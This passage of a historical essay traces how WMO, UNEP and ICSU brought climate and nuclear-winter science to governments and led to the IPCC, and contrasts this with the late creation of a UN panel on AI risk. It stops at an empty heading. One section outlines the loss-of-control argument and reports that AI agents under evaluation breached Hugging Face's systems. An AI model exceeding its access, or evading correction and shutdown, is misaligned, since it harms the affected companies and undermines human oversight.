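# From Villach 1985 to the IPCC: how governments took up climate risk, and why machine intelligence had no such body

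## The organisations, the two warnings and the question

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate science for the world's governments. It has 195 member states and does no research of its own. Hundreds of volunteer scientists write its reports from the published literature (IPCC, 2021). Two United Nations organisations set it up in 1988. Three years earlier, scientists from 29 countries had met at Villach in Austria and concluded that carbon dioxide and similar gases could warm the world more than at any time in human history.

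People have worried about machine intelligence for nearly as long as electronic computers have existed, but for most of that time there was no body like the IPCC to assess the risk. The first international scientific assessment appeared in 2024, as an interim report by experts whom the British government had convened. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly established the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members. The panel's *Preliminary Report* was published on 1 July 2026, a few days before governments met in Geneva to discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

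The three years from Villach to the IPCC understate how long climate scientists waited, because the count starts at a conference. Shardul Agrawala (1997), in *Explaining the Evolution of the IPCC Structure and Process*, traces the theory of the greenhouse effect to papers of 1863 and 1896, and the regular monitoring of carbon dioxide to the late 1950s. The IPCC came ninety-two years after the 1896 paper, while the UN panel on machine intelligence came sixty-five years after the first well-known warning, in 1960. So climate scientists did not get a hearing faster overall. But by 1985 they had a set of standing organisations that could take a finding and put it in front of governments, which people worried about machine intelligence lacked. The question is how much of the difference those organisations explain.

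### The two warnings

Sunlight passes fairly freely through the atmosphere and warms the land and sea, which give the energy back as infrared radiation. Water vapour, carbon dioxide, methane and some other gases absorb part of that infrared and send some of it back down, so the surface stays warmer than it would be without them. If people add more of these gases, less energy leaves the planet than arrives, and the surface and lower air warm until the two flows match again. The oceans take up heat slowly, so the full warming comes well after the gases are added. Scientists usually measure the effect as the warming that would eventually follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. An international assessment from the mid-1980s estimated that this warming would be about as large as the change from the last ice age to the present. According to Wendy Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International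 Agenda for Climate Change*, the same assessment recorded a rise in carbon dioxide from 315 parts per million in 1958 to 343 in 1984, about 9 per cent in 26 years. On carbon dioxide alone, a doubling would come somewhere between 2050 and some time after 2100. But methane, nitrous oxide, ozone and the chlorofluorocarbons in spray cans and refrigerators absorb infrared too. With these included, the atmosphere could reach the equivalent of a doubling as early as the third decade of the twenty-first century. The idea of adding the gases together was still unfamiliar enough that *Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases Established Jointly by WMO, UNEP, and ICSU*, a notice about a meeting in July 1986, explained "greenhouse gases" as an informal term.

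The worry about machine intelligence is that people could lose control of it. Suppose engineers build a machine that can match or exceed human thinking, and give it a goal. People are bad at writing down everything they care about, so the goal will probably leave something out, and a machine that plans well enough may get round attempts to correct it or switch it off. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made an early version of this argument in 1960, and the statistician I. J. Good added in 1965 that such a machine could design still better ones. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, similarly defines loss of control as humans being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, names three conditions for it: a misaligned goal, the capability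 to pursue that goal, and surroundings that allow it. The panel wrote after AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In 1985 nobody had such an incident to study, so the case rested on reasoning about machines that did not yet exist, whereas climate scientists could point to rising measurements.

### WMO, UNEP and ICSU

Three organisations sponsored the Villach conference. They differed in who belonged to them, and much of the later history turns on that.

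The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is the UN agency of national weather services. These services work together because forecasters need observations from other countries. John Zillman's *A History of Climate Activities* (2009) dates their co-operation to 1873 and the International Meteorological Organization, a non-governmental body that co-ordinated the work for more than seventy years. Governments then replaced it with WMO, an organisation of states. Under the *Convention of the World Meteorological Organization* (1947), as it now stands, a state or territory can join only if it has a weather service. WMO's *Members* currently lists 187 states and 6 territories. They meet in a Congress about every four years, where each has one vote and most decisions need a two-thirds majority. Between Congresses, an Executive Council meets at least once a year. The members share the costs, and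 the permanent staff may not take instructions from any government.

Under the convention, each member's principal delegate should be the director of its weather service, a clause that matters more for this history than the voting rules. Directors also fill most of the Executive Council. They can read a paper on atmospheric physics, and they run public agencies at home, so once a climate finding had persuaded them, each of their governments already had an official who understood it.

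The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) is younger than WMO, and states do not join it as they join WMO because it is a programme of the UN itself. The UN General Assembly's resolution *Institutional and financial arrangements for international environmental co-operation* (1972) set up a Governing Council of 58 states, a small secretariat under an Executive Director, and an Environment Fund to which governments contribute voluntarily. Mostafa Tolba, an Egyptian scientist, was Executive Director in the 1980s. An assembly of all 193 UN members has since replaced the council, a change that UNEP dates to 2013.

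The council reported every year to the General Assembly, which had given it the duty of keeping the world's environment under review so that governments would give proper attention to "emerging environmental problems of wide international significance". The Executive Director could bring any matter to the council that seemed to need its attention, and could draw on the fund for monitoring, research and assessment. An official at UNEP who became alarmed about carbon dioxide therefore did not have to argue that the subject was UNEP's business.

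The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU) was a federation of international unions for single sciences, such as physics or crystallography, and national academies or research councils. It had no governments as members. In 1993 it had 20 unions and 75 national members, according to the International Union of Crystallography (IUCr) representative to ICSU. ICSU made grants to the unions, ran committees on subjects that no single science could cover, such as the environment, Antarctica and space, and offered advice on scientific questions that crossed borders. The IUCr representative called it, "to a certain extent", the social conscience of science. According to the International Science Council's *A brief history*, ICSU was founded in Brussels in 1931 and merged with a similar council for the social sciences in 2018 to form the present organisation.

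An intergovernmental body has states as its members, and their representatives take its decisions. WMO is one, and UNEP's council was another. A non-governmental scientific body has academies, scientific unions or professional societies as its members. The distinction is not always clear, because some academies are state institutions funded by the state. The UN classifies organisations mainly by how they were established. Under a resolution of the UN's Economic and Social Council, or ECOSOC (1996), an organisation counts as non-governmental if no government or treaty established it. It may even accept members chosen by governments, provided that they do not interfere with the free expression of its views. By that test ICSU was clearly non-governmental, and the meteorologists' organisation changed from non-governmental to intergovernmental when states signed the convention of 1947.

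Governments find it harder to ignore the findings of an organisation they own, but they also influence those findings. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* (2026), Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the trade-off. Governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence to be credible. A federation of academies has that freedom, but governments don't have to respond to it. ICSU faced this tension after helping to bring climate to governments' attention, because the scientists from the Villach meetings wanted to keep research independent of governments, according to a history the International Science Council wrote for the IPCC's thirtieth anniversary. WMO and UNEP founded the IPCC without ICSU.

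### Assessments and scientific hosts

An assessment is an organised review of existing research, written to inform decisions. Its writers collect published work, judge how reliable it is, and say where experts agree and disagree. According to Franz, the people who commission assessments intend them to lead to policy or further research. This separates an assessment from an ordinary review article, which a specialist writes for other specialists.

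Much of an assessment's value comes from its sponsors. Agrawala argues that on climate, where the uncertainties were large and the economic stakes high, the effect of scientific opinion on policy depended on who put it forward and how they had reached it, as well as on its content. Franz goes further, arguing that the science at Villach in 1985 was not significantly different from that in earlier assessments. If that is right, new findings cannot be the main reason governments began to listen in the second half of the 1980s, and the organisations behind the conference deserve closer attention.

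There is no settled name for a standing international organisation that has staff, money and a mandate, and can convene experts on a subject and pass their findings to governments. This report calls it a "scientific host". A scientific host performs five functions.

- It gathers data, or gets others to gather them. WMO exists largely for this purpose. ICSU did it too, through the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58, in which almost 70 countries took part. Money from that programme helped the American scientist Charles Keeling to start the carbon dioxide record on Mauna Loa in Hawaii, which observers still continue.
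- It convenes experts who would not otherwise meet. At an earlier Villach meeting, in 1980, the three sponsors brought together physicists, chemists, meteorologists and geographers, most of whom had been studying the problem inside their own disciplines.
- It pays for the work. UNEP put up most of the money for the assessment behind the 1985 conference, with contributions from WMO, ICSU, two Swedish institutions and an American research institute.
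- It lends its name. A statement from a meeting that two UN bodies and the world's academies have called is harder to dismiss as the opinion of a few enthusiasts.
- It has a channel to ministries. WMO had the directors of the weather services, and UNEP had its council and the annual report to the General Assembly.

None of the three did all of this well alone. ICSU could find the scientists but had no direct access to government ministries. UNEP had money and a broad mandate but only a small secretariat. WMO had the data and the officials, but its members were weather services, and climate change also concerned crops, forests and coastlines. Zillman records that WMO's Congress recognised this in 1979 and asked UNEP, ICSU and other organisations to share in its new climate programme. The host that mattered for climate was a partnership whose members had worked together for years.

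Computing had international organisations as well. The International Federation for Information Processing (IFIP) has linked national computing societies since 1960, and the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics (IBI), in Rome, had states as its members until they dissolved it in 1988. Neither carried a warning about machine intelligence to governments. A better-built organisation might not have done so either, because it could only have passed on what its experts were prepared to sign. By the time of the 1985 conference, Keeling had been recording a rise in carbon dioxide for 27 years. It is much less clear what a committee of computer scientists could have agreed to say about machine intelligence that year, or whether they would have wanted to say anything.

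### Timeline, 1957 to 1992

The climate dates come mainly from Zillman and the International Science Council.

| Year | Climate | Computing and machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–58 | International Geophysical Year; Keeling starts the carbon dioxide record on Mauna Loa | Frank Rosenblatt demonstrates the perceptron, an early learning program |
| 1960–61 | UN General Assembly asks WMO and ICSU to work together on weather and climate (1961) | Wiener publishes his warning; national computing societies found IFIP (both 1960) |
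| 1965–67 | WMO and ICSU launch the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (1967) | Good publishes his essay on an "ultraintelligent machine" (1965) |
| 1972–73 | UN General Assembly creates UNEP (1972) | James Lighthill's critical survey of AI research appears in Britain (1973) |
| 1979–80 | First World Climate Conference (1979); first Villach meeting on carbon dioxide (1980) | Researchers found the American Association for Artificial Intelligence (1979) |
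| 1982 | Work on the international carbon dioxide assessment begins in Stockholm | Japan's government starts its Fifth Generation computer project |
| 1985 | Villach conference | |
| 1986 | WMO, UNEP and ICSU set up the Advisory Group on Greenhouse Gases | David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularise backpropagation, a method for training neural networks |
| 1988 | Toronto conference (June); first session of the IPCC (November) | Member states dissolve the IBI |
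| 1990 | First IPCC assessment report; Second World Climate Conference | |
| 1992 | Governments sign the UN climate convention at Rio de Janeiro | Japan's Fifth Generation project ends |

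## The research network that weather science had already built, 1957 to 1979

Between 1957 and 1979, the Cold War and forecasters' need for one another's observations produced most of the international research network that climate scientists later used, though very little of it had to do with warming. The American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026) reports that the programmes of these decades chiefly studied daily weather, not climate.

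In 1905 the French meteorologist Léon Teisserenc de Bort proposed a worldwide weather network that would report by telegraph. The non-governmental International Meteorological Organization managed only monthly and annual averages from about 500 land stations, most of which sent their figures by post. The figures for 1911 came out in 1917, and later volumes were up to thirteen years late, according to *Meteorology as Infrastructural Globalism* (Edwards, 2006). Its secretariat never had more than $20,000 a year, and national weather services could ignore its standards. Its successor, the World Meteorological Organization, spent about $300,000 a year in the early 1950s and nearly $4 million by 1968. Members could still refuse any recommendation, but they had to notify the secretary-general and give reasons.

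### The International Geophysical Year

ICSU started the International Geophysical Year of 1957–58 to study the oceans, the magnetic field, the electrically charged upper atmosphere and the weather as parts of a "single physical system". The academies organised it and governments paid for it, partly for reasons of their own. Both superpowers used it to show off their technology and to advertise peaceful coexistence. Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, was nominally one of its experiments. About 67 nations took part in the whole programme, though its organisers claimed about 100 for the atmospheric part.

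WMO helped to plan the weather work. Three lines of stations ran from pole to pole, one through Europe and Africa, one through the Americas, and one through Japan and Australia. Observers along these lines took readings on the same agreed days. The weather network had about 2,100 surface stations and 650 that measured the upper air, while the networks for the magnetic field and the charged upper atmosphere had about 250 each.

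All these readings were meant to go to three data centres, one in the United States, one in the Soviet Union and one at WMO in Geneva, each paid for by its host. Compiling them took until 1961. At WMO's Congress in 1959, some delegates wanted to make the Geneva centre permanent. Most did not, and opponents feared it would take resources from the national services, so each country went back to publishing its own data. Edwards describes the International Geophysical Year as a proof of concept that fell short of a permanent infrastructure.

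The International Science Council acknowledges that greenhouse gases were not a priority for the organisers. But the Mauna Loa carbon dioxide record, which the organisers helped to fund, probably strengthened the later case about warming more than the 2,100 weather stations did.

### Satellites and World Weather Watch

Sputnik also gave governments a new reason to care about meteorology. A satellite could watch the weather over oceans and deserts where nobody took readings. It could also photograph another country's airfields, but only when the sky was clear, so military planners wanted better cloud forecasts. They also worried that no treaty defined how high a nation's airspace reached. Edwards follows the historian Walter McDougall in arguing that the American government had a covert aim in promoting peaceful satellites. If the whole world benefited from them every day, other governments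 would be slower to object to spy satellites.

President Kennedy offered co-operation "in weather prediction and eventually in weather control" in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 25 September 1961, which also included proposals on arms control. In December the Assembly unanimously adopted Resolution 1721 (text in WMO's *The World Weather Watch at 50*, 2013). The resolution asked WMO to study, in consultation with ICSU and others, how to improve forecasting and to learn more about the "basic physical forces affecting climate and the possibility of large-scale weather modification".

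WMO gave the job to an American, Harry Wexler, and a Russian, V. Bugaev, and by June 1962 it had a report that proposed a World Weather Watch. The Assembly responded that December with a second resolution, which also invited ICSU to plan research to go with the Watch, and in 1963 with a third, which asked states to co-operate. According to Rasmussen's *International Cooperation in Meteorology*, these resolutions greatly helped the countries' representatives at WMO when they sought support for the programme at home. WMO's Congress approved the concept in 1963 and the first working plan, for 1968 to 1971, in 1967.

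World Weather Watch had no observing stations of its own. Each member owned and ran its facilities, and WMO set the standards and co-ordinated the exchange of reports. These went from national centres to regional hubs and on to world centres in Melbourne, Moscow and Washington, which produced forecasts for a hemisphere or the globe and sent them back over the same lines. So a country that could afford only a handful of stations received forecasts it could not have computed itself. The Executive Office of the President's *World Weather Program* (1980), a plan for the US Congress, counted about 3,800 surface stations, 735 upper-air stations, 7,300 volunteer ships and 15,000 bulletins a day.

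WMO members paid for their own stations, and richer members helped poorer ones with equipment, training and some cash. This aid came to $45.3 million between 1968 and 1978, including $16 million from the United States. Edwards puts the American share in the 1960s much higher, and says the Soviet Union gave about half as much as the United States, nearly all of it in kind. WMO and its partners had spent about $55 million by 1972, counting earlier schemes and money from UN development funds. They had sent out some 700 expert missions and awarded 1,500 fellowships, in about 100 countries. Many of these were new states that had inherited hardly any weather service, and their governments now employed trained meteorologists who worked to common standards.

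Politics interfered with the network. WMO admitted only states that the UN recognised, which kept the People's Republic of China from becoming a full member, and China shared no weather data before 1956. The Soviet Union withheld the locations of some northern stations. But the routine exchange was hard to stop. The Cuban and American weather services kept exchanging readings even during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

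### GARP and its global experiment

The research that the General Assembly had asked for became the Global Atmospheric Research Programme (GARP), which WMO and ICSU set up jointly in 1967. It grew out of the committee on atmospheric sciences chaired by Bert Bolin, a Swedish meteorologist who later became the first chairman of the IPCC. Encyclopædia Universalis' *GARP (Global Atmospheric Research Program)* credits him with launching the programme. A committee of twelve scientists ran it. WMO could concentrate on the daily operation of World Weather Watch, while ICSU brought in the academies and their researchers.

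GARP aimed to extend useful forecasts beyond two weeks and to understand the physical basis of climate. The two aims fitted together because both depended on computer models. A forecaster enters the observed state of today's atmosphere into a model and calculates how the air will move over the next few days. A climate scientist uses similar techniques to simulate years or decades, and can rerun the simulation with one condition changed, such as the amount of carbon dioxide. Both need good observations, and gaps in them are a much bigger problem for a computer model than for a human forecaster with a weather map. According to *A Vast Machine* (Edwards, 2010), laboratories specialising in climate modelling had appeared around the world by the 1970s.

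A first large field experiment, in the tropical Atlantic in 1974, examined how small tropical weather systems affect the wider circulation. The Global Weather Experiment followed from December 1978 to November 1979. Nearly all of WMO's 147 member countries took part through their ordinary stations, and 67 countries and seven international institutions made extra contributions. Eight countries supplied more than 300 drifting buoys for the southern oceans, where few ships go. American aircraft dropped over 4,000 instruments by parachute to measure tropical winds. About 40 research ships filled gaps between the flights and the islands, 13 of them from the Soviet Union, six from the United States and two from China. Much of the ships' wind-measuring equipment came through WMO, with money from Saudi Arabia, the United States, UNEP and the UN's development programme.

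The plan needed five satellites in fixed positions above the equator, and the Soviet one was going to be late. American agencies paid to move an old, partly broken satellite over the Indian Ocean, and the European Space Agency received its data at a station in Spain. The governments did this mainly to improve forecasts. Climate was the last of the experiment's four objectives, and the planners recognised that they could learn only a limited amount about it from a single year of observations.

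Twelve scientists could design an experiment like this, but only governments could commit the satellites and research ships. By 1976 governments had held a planning meeting, and the WMO's *Report of the Inter-governmental Planning Meeting for the First GARP Global Experiment* (1976) appeared in GARP's own series. An Intergovernmental Panel on the First GARP Global Experiment steered the effort. It presumably dealt more with resources and timetables than with scientific conclusions. Bo Döös, a Swedish meteorologist with experience of the panel, later used it as a model when American officials were designing what became the IPCC.

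Researchers spent years working on the experiment's data, which passed through 22 centres before reaching the world data centres set up for the International Geophysical Year. Rasmussen reports that many of the experiment's instruments and methods became a regular part of World Weather Watch. The experiment also set a precedent for scientists from a non-governmental federation to choose the research questions and governments to commit the resources.

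### The expert panels of the mid-1970s

Meanwhile governments had asked about climate, but they worried more about cold and drought than about warming. A long drought had devastated the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, and the northern hemisphere had several very cold winters in the early 1970s. Some journalists took these as signs of a coming ice age. In 1974 a special session of the UN General Assembly called on WMO to study climate change, and WMO's Executive Committee appointed a panel of experts.

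The panel's final report came out in 1977. Zillman says that it largely dismissed the talk of global cooling and reaffirmed the general expectation of greenhouse warming. (Agrawala counts two panels, one that WMO's council set up in 1974 and another under a General Assembly mandate in 1975. Zillman describes only one, and the two accounts are hard to reconcile.)

The General Assembly had put a question to an intergovernmental organisation, which had gathered experts, and the experts had answered that warming was to be expected. No government changed its policy, which suggests that going through the right channels was not enough. Agrawala argues that the science was still too sketchy to justify interest from policymakers. That is surely part of the reason, but the panel's advice seems just as important. The panel stressed making better use of existing knowledge to live with natural swings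 in climate, which was a sensible reply to governments worried about drought but gave ministers nothing to decide about coal or oil.

Inside WMO, the report inspired early plans for a climate programme and led to the decision to hold a world conference.

### The First World Climate Conference

The conference met in Geneva from 12 to 23 February 1979. WMO convened it with UNEP, ICSU and the UN agencies for food, health and education. Robert White of the United States chaired the organising committee. He had represented his country at WMO's 1967 Congress and pressed there for the money to build World Weather Watch.

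A workshop at Laxenburg, near Vienna, had planned the conference the year before. The organisers commissioned review papers on the state of knowledge, circulated them and had them revised after discussion. The International Science Council regards this method as a standard for many later efforts. About 350 specialists from 53 countries and 24 international organisations attended the first week. They came from agriculture, water, energy, medicine and economics as well as meteorology. About 100 invited experts stayed on for the second week, and at the end the organisers issued a declaration.

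The declaration urged nations to make full use of what they knew about climate, to improve that knowledge, and to "foresee and prevent potential man-made changes in climate" that might harm humanity. Agrawala writes that the conference made no calls for policy action. Although the declaration spoke of prevention, the immediate measures that the conference suggested were about using climate information in economic planning, rather than specific preventive steps such as burning less fuel. The conference mainly asked for support for WMO's proposed World Climate Programme, which, according to the summary of WMO's *Proceedings of the World Climate Conference* (1979), deserved "the strongest support of all nations".

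The participants attended by invitation and were mostly scientists, with some officials. They could not have committed their governments to much, and it is unclear whether they wanted to. Agrawala judged that the evidence in 1979 was enough to provoke interest but not serious international concern.

WMO's Congress created the World Climate Programme that spring, in four parts.

- The data programme collected and managed climate records, and WMO gave it to one of its own technical commissions.
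- The applications programme was for putting climate knowledge to practical use, in farming or water supply for instance.
- The research programme took over from GARP, again under WMO and ICSU jointly. It was to find out how far scientists could predict climate and how far people influenced it.
- The impact programme studied what changes in climate do to societies, and WMO invited UNEP to lead it.

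The invitation gave UNEP a formal role in the climate question. The three partners later held expert meetings at Villach in 1980 and 1983.

Delegates to the Congress also considered calling a conference of ministers and setting up an intergovernmental body to co-ordinate the whole programme, but decided that this would be premature. WMO's *World Climate Programme* (1979) records that in June the secretary-general sent the conference declaration and the resolution creating the programme to the UN's Economic and Social Council. There was therefore a route to governments, but it was used to request research.

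The American plan of April 1980 suggests how a well-informed government understood that message. Officials at the Executive Office of the President began their explanation of why the world needed a climate programme with drought in the Sahel, floods along the Ganges, two hard winters in North America and locusts. Further down, they listed the possibility that human activities might alter the climate as one of several reasons.

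### Did observing systems make the institutions?

Paul Edwards, a historian of computing and climate science, explains this history with an idea he calls "infrastructural globalism". In *A Vast Machine* he argues that building technical systems to gather global data helped create global institutions and ways of thinking globally.

Edwards argues that forecasting by computer needs data from the whole planet, which no country can gather alone, so countries need common standards and a permanent organisation to maintain them. Once the shared system works, few states could afford to leave and build a replacement, so co-operation that began as voluntary becomes nearly obligatory. Meanwhile the measurements accumulate, scientists resolve contradictions between instruments, and uncertainty shrinks. Governments then find it hard to reject conclusions drawn from a system that they own and use every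 day. In the earlier essay Edwards adds that the system involved governments first through their weather services and later, through the IPCC, at the level of political leaders and legislatures.

Parts of this argument hold up well. When some European governments considered selling their weather data in the 1990s, WMO defined a basic set that members must share freely, and most governments complied. GARP's intergovernmental panel is an even better example than the ones Edwards stresses. Governments needed a joint body because the experiment required ships and satellites, and the people who designed the IPCC later copied the panel's intergovernmental form.

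States signed WMO's convention in 1947, eight years before routine computer forecasting began in the United States and ten years before Sputnik. Earlier data networks had created some of the pressure for the convention, since the weather services could not agree on codes and standards without official backing. But pressure also came from meteorologists who had watched a rival intergovernmental commission for aviation take over part of their work, a concern that had little to do with observing the planet. WMO built World Weather Watch afterwards. The institution therefore made the observing system at least as much as the observing system made the institution. Edwards would probably accept this, since he describes infrastructures and the people who build them as shaping each other.

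A more serious difficulty is that forecasters need today's readings quickly and have little use for them a week later, while climate scientists need readings that remain comparable over decades, even though stations move and instruments change. In a passage quoted in Danny Reviews' review of *A Vast Machine*, Edwards describes climate scientists' "long litany of frustrations" with an observing system built around forecasting. From the 1970s, they had to re-examine old records, often one measurement at a time, to work out how to interpret them. Models combined with past observations have supplied consistent global data only since about 1990.

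The weather network's temperature record can't have been what alarmed the scientists at Villach in 1985. By Edwards's own account, modelling had outpaced observational knowledge of the global climate, and for years sceptical politicians could correctly say that the observations showed no convincing signal. His evidence that the data won governments over comes mostly from the IPCC's 1995 and 2001 reports, so it helps to explain why governments kept accepting the panel's findings but explains much less about why they created the panel in 1988.

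Governments have also acted on weaker science when less was at stake. Agrawala thinks the scientific case on climate in 1985 was probably much stronger than the one on acid rain in 1979, when governments signed a convention on acid rain. Acting on climate threatened the energy supply of whole economies. Accepting the science did not settle the policy either. In the United States, the Bush administration eventually acknowledged that human activity was warming the planet but still declined to ratify the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on emissions.

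The timing is also a reason not to give the network too much credit. World Weather Watch and GARP were both under way by 1968, but for more than a decade neither produced a warning that governments acted on. Such a network doesn't generate warnings by itself, but it probably shortened the wait for government action once scientists had a warning they were willing to sign, because Bolin, Döös and the directors of the weather services had already worked together for years.

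## How ICSU assessed nuclear winter and carbon dioxide before the IPCC

GARP and World Weather Watch gave scientists data and colleagues, but neither programme was responsible for telling outsiders what the experts jointly believed. ICSU's Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE), founded in 1969, had that role. Between 1982 and 1985, SCOPE ran two large assessments of threats to the world's climate, one on smoke from a nuclear war and one on greenhouse gases. Only the greenhouse assessment led to a permanent body, the IPCC.

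### How a SCOPE assessment worked

In the mid-1980s SCOPE's members were 36 national academies or research councils and 18 scientific unions and committees. Their representatives met every three years in a General Assembly, and an Executive Committee ran SCOPE in between. Its mandate was to review what scientists knew about man-made changes in the environment and to advise research centres and environmental agencies (reprinted in Pittock, Ackerman and colleagues, *Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*, 1986).

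At least as of 2000, according to UN Earthwatch's *Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment*, a member usually proposed a subject and SCOPE's assembly approved it. ICSU's assembly could also set a task. In the 1970s it asked SCOPE to report on the most urgent environmental issues and say where scientists agreed, where their judgements differed and what needed more research. UN bodies, especially UNEP, could pay for work under contract.

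In the interview *Gilbert F. White*, the American geographer, who was SCOPE's president for six years, described three tests for choosing a subject. It had to have large international significance, and it had to cross disciplines, because otherwise one of the scientific unions would handle it. SCOPE also had to be able to recruit first-rate scientists for it, which favoured hazards that good scientists were already studying. White said money had never been a problem once a subject met these tests.

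SCOPE's money came from the national committees, ICSU, UNESCO, the French environment ministry, UN contracts, foundations and industry. It needed little for salaries because the scientists volunteered their time, according to Chemistry International's *Scientific Committee on Problems of the Environment (SCOPE)* (1999). A steering or advisory committee guided each project's plan of work. Authors wrote chapters and, for large projects, debated the evidence at workshops. SCOPE published the results as numbered books. By 1985 there were 27, including three on the carbon cycle, and governments had no duty to respond to any of them.

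### The nuclear winter study

In April 1982 *Ambio*, a journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, published a paper by Paul Crutzen and John Birks on the atmosphere after a nuclear war. They had meant to write about ozone and regional air quality, but they also made the new suggestion that smoke from burning cities and forests might block enough sunlight to change the weather.

SCOPE's assembly met in Ottawa that June and concluded that the risk of nuclear war "overshadows all other hazards to humanity and its habitat". In September ICSU's General Assembly called for a special committee and an "unemotional, nonpolitical, authoritative and readily understandable" report, according to the foreword to SCOPE's *Ecological and Agricultural Effects*. Sir Frederick Warner, a British chemical engineer, chaired a nine-member steering committee that included Crutzen, White and a member of the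 Soviet academy. The committee agreed from the outset to keep public policy out of the report. White recalled that the study took a year to organise because SCOPE would not go ahead without both American and Soviet scientists.

After planning meetings in London and Stockholm, the scientists held workshops in New Delhi, Leningrad, Paris, Hiroshima and Tokyo, Delft, Toronto, Caracas and Melbourne, and a last one at the University of Essex, where the project had its office. White explained that they moved around to reach scientists in each country and to get a global view of the problem. The Royal Society of London paid for the office. Academies and research institutes in other countries hosted most of the workshops, and five American foundations, among them Carnegie and Mellon, gave the large grants for travel. The United Nations University hosted a workshop, but the foreword does not list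 UNEP or WMO among the project's supporters.

Sources differ on how many people took part. The foreword gives approximately 300 scientists from more than 30 countries. In an interview before the report was public, White said "more than 200" from over 30 countries. The count may have grown after the interview, or White may have left out people who only attended a workshop.

The physical volume had six principal authors, three of whom had helped to create the hypothesis they were assessing. Crutzen had raised the smoke problem in 1982, and Richard Turco and Thomas Ackerman were among the five scientists who published the first nuclear winter calculations in 1983. They knew the subject as well as anyone, but a sceptic could reasonably have asked for more independent assessors. The project did have outside reviewers, and the volume addressed at least one awkward result, a 1985 calculation by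 two researchers that attacks on rural targets would burn 10 to 100 times less fuel than earlier studies assumed. The SCOPE volume questioned some of their assumptions and gave a figure about ten times higher than theirs. The dispute had limited effect on the conclusions, because most of the dangerous smoke would come from cities.

The physical argument runs from fires to smoke, from smoke to sunlight, and from sunlight to temperature. Turco (1986) reprints the volume's summary in *Recent Assessments of the Environmental Consequences of Nuclear War*. The authors took a war in which the two alliances used about 6,000 megatons, half of their combined arsenals, in more than 12,000 warheads. They then worked through these steps:

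- If a quarter or so of the wood and paper in the cities of Europe, North America and the Soviet Union burned, it would produce tens of millions to more than 100 million tonnes of smoke. Burning a similar share of the oil, plastics and asphalt would add 50 to 150 million tonnes of much sootier smoke. Fewer than 100 of the largest urban areas contained enough fuel for this.
- Rain would wash out 30 to 50 per cent of the smoke on the first day. The authors called this assumption a major uncertainty in every study of the subject. On their figures, 50 to 150 million tonnes would remain, including about 30 million tonnes of black carbon.
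- That much black carbon, spread over the middle latitudes of the northern hemisphere, would cut the sunlight reaching the ground by at least 90 per cent.
- In a war between spring and early autumn, land under dense smoke could become 20 to 40°C colder than normal within a few days. In winter the extra cooling would be much smaller.

The summer monsoon could almost disappear. Smoke that rose high enough could stay up for a year or more and keep the world several degrees cooler. Nitrogen oxides from the explosions could also destroy an estimated 10 to 30 per cent of the northern hemisphere's ozone layer within months.

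Mark Harwell and Thomas Hutchinson led the work on the ecological and agricultural volume. Its introduction argues that most of the dead would starve, and that few people would freeze to death or die from a few weeks of darkness. For farming, a lasting drop of a few degrees could matter more than the severity of the first cold spell, so SCOPE considered much of the physicists' argument about the first weeks irrelevant. Rice harvests in the northern hemisphere would largely fail during the acute phase. Countries that were not bombed would lose food imports and fuel as well as warmth. The foreword adds that even if the climate did not change, damage to farming and food distribution would threaten a large part of the world's population.

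Warner's committee divided the uncertainty into two kinds. The first was about what people would do, such as how many weapons they would use and on which targets, and research could not reduce it. The second came from gaps in physics and biology and from the limits of the models. For example, no one had ever measured the smoke from fires of this size, so the committee had to extrapolate from much smaller ones. It dealt with the first kind by studying ranges of smoke or cooling that did not depend on any one war plan, and aimed for a "middle ground" between the mildest and worst cases. The biologists asked how vulnerable crops and food stocks were to a given shock, so they did not have to wait for the physicists to agree.

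The committee reported a general consensus but not unanimity. It wrote that there was "substantial reason to believe" a major war could cause large drops in light and temperature, and that ignoring the possibility would be a grave error. It declined to give a single estimate of the consequences for people. Harwell was less cautious at the launch in Washington in September 1985. According to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Nuclear Winter’ Seen Killing More Than Atomic Blasts*, Harwell said that 1 to 4 billion people, out of a world population of about 4.6 billion, could die from indirect effects, and that more people could die in India than in the United States and the Soviet Union together.

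Later studies first found that the cooling would be milder, and then that it would last longer. In 1986 the climate scientists Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider argued from a three-dimensional model that the result would be more like autumn than winter. SCOPE's scientists met again in Moscow in March 1988, and that year the magazine *Environment* reported their revised estimate that summer temperatures could fall by as much as 15 to 30°C in some regions for days to weeks. They now thought that each particle of smoke would absorb nearly five times as much light as early studies had assumed, but that the fires would make less smoke, and these changes roughly cancelled out. The ecological findings had hardly changed, and they still thought that most of the world's people could be at risk of starvation. In 2007 Alan Robock, who had been at the Moscow meeting, and two colleagues ran a modern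 climate model with 150 million tonnes of smoke. The average global cooling was 7 to 8°C, and about half of it remained after ten years. The 1985 report has held up fairly well, because it gave a wide range for the first weeks and included a warning that the following years had been analysed much less.

Governments responded but created no permanent body. The US Defense Department had already told Congress in March 1985 that nuclear winter was possible but gave no reason to change American strategy. In December the UN General Assembly requested its own study. A group of experts completed it in 1988, concluded that a major nuclear war carried a high risk of disrupting the global environment, and had no further task. The UN did not vote to create another panel on the effects of nuclear war until December 2024. That panel has 21 members, is due to report in 2027 and has no mandate beyond that.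 Britain, France and Russia voted against creating it.

The science may still have had influence. Mikhail Gorbachev, the former Soviet leader, said in 2000 that Soviet and American models of nuclear winter had been a great stimulus to act on disarmament. He was speaking more than a decade later and credited the models in general, but his statement is a reason not to judge success only by whether a permanent body was created.

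### The carbon dioxide study

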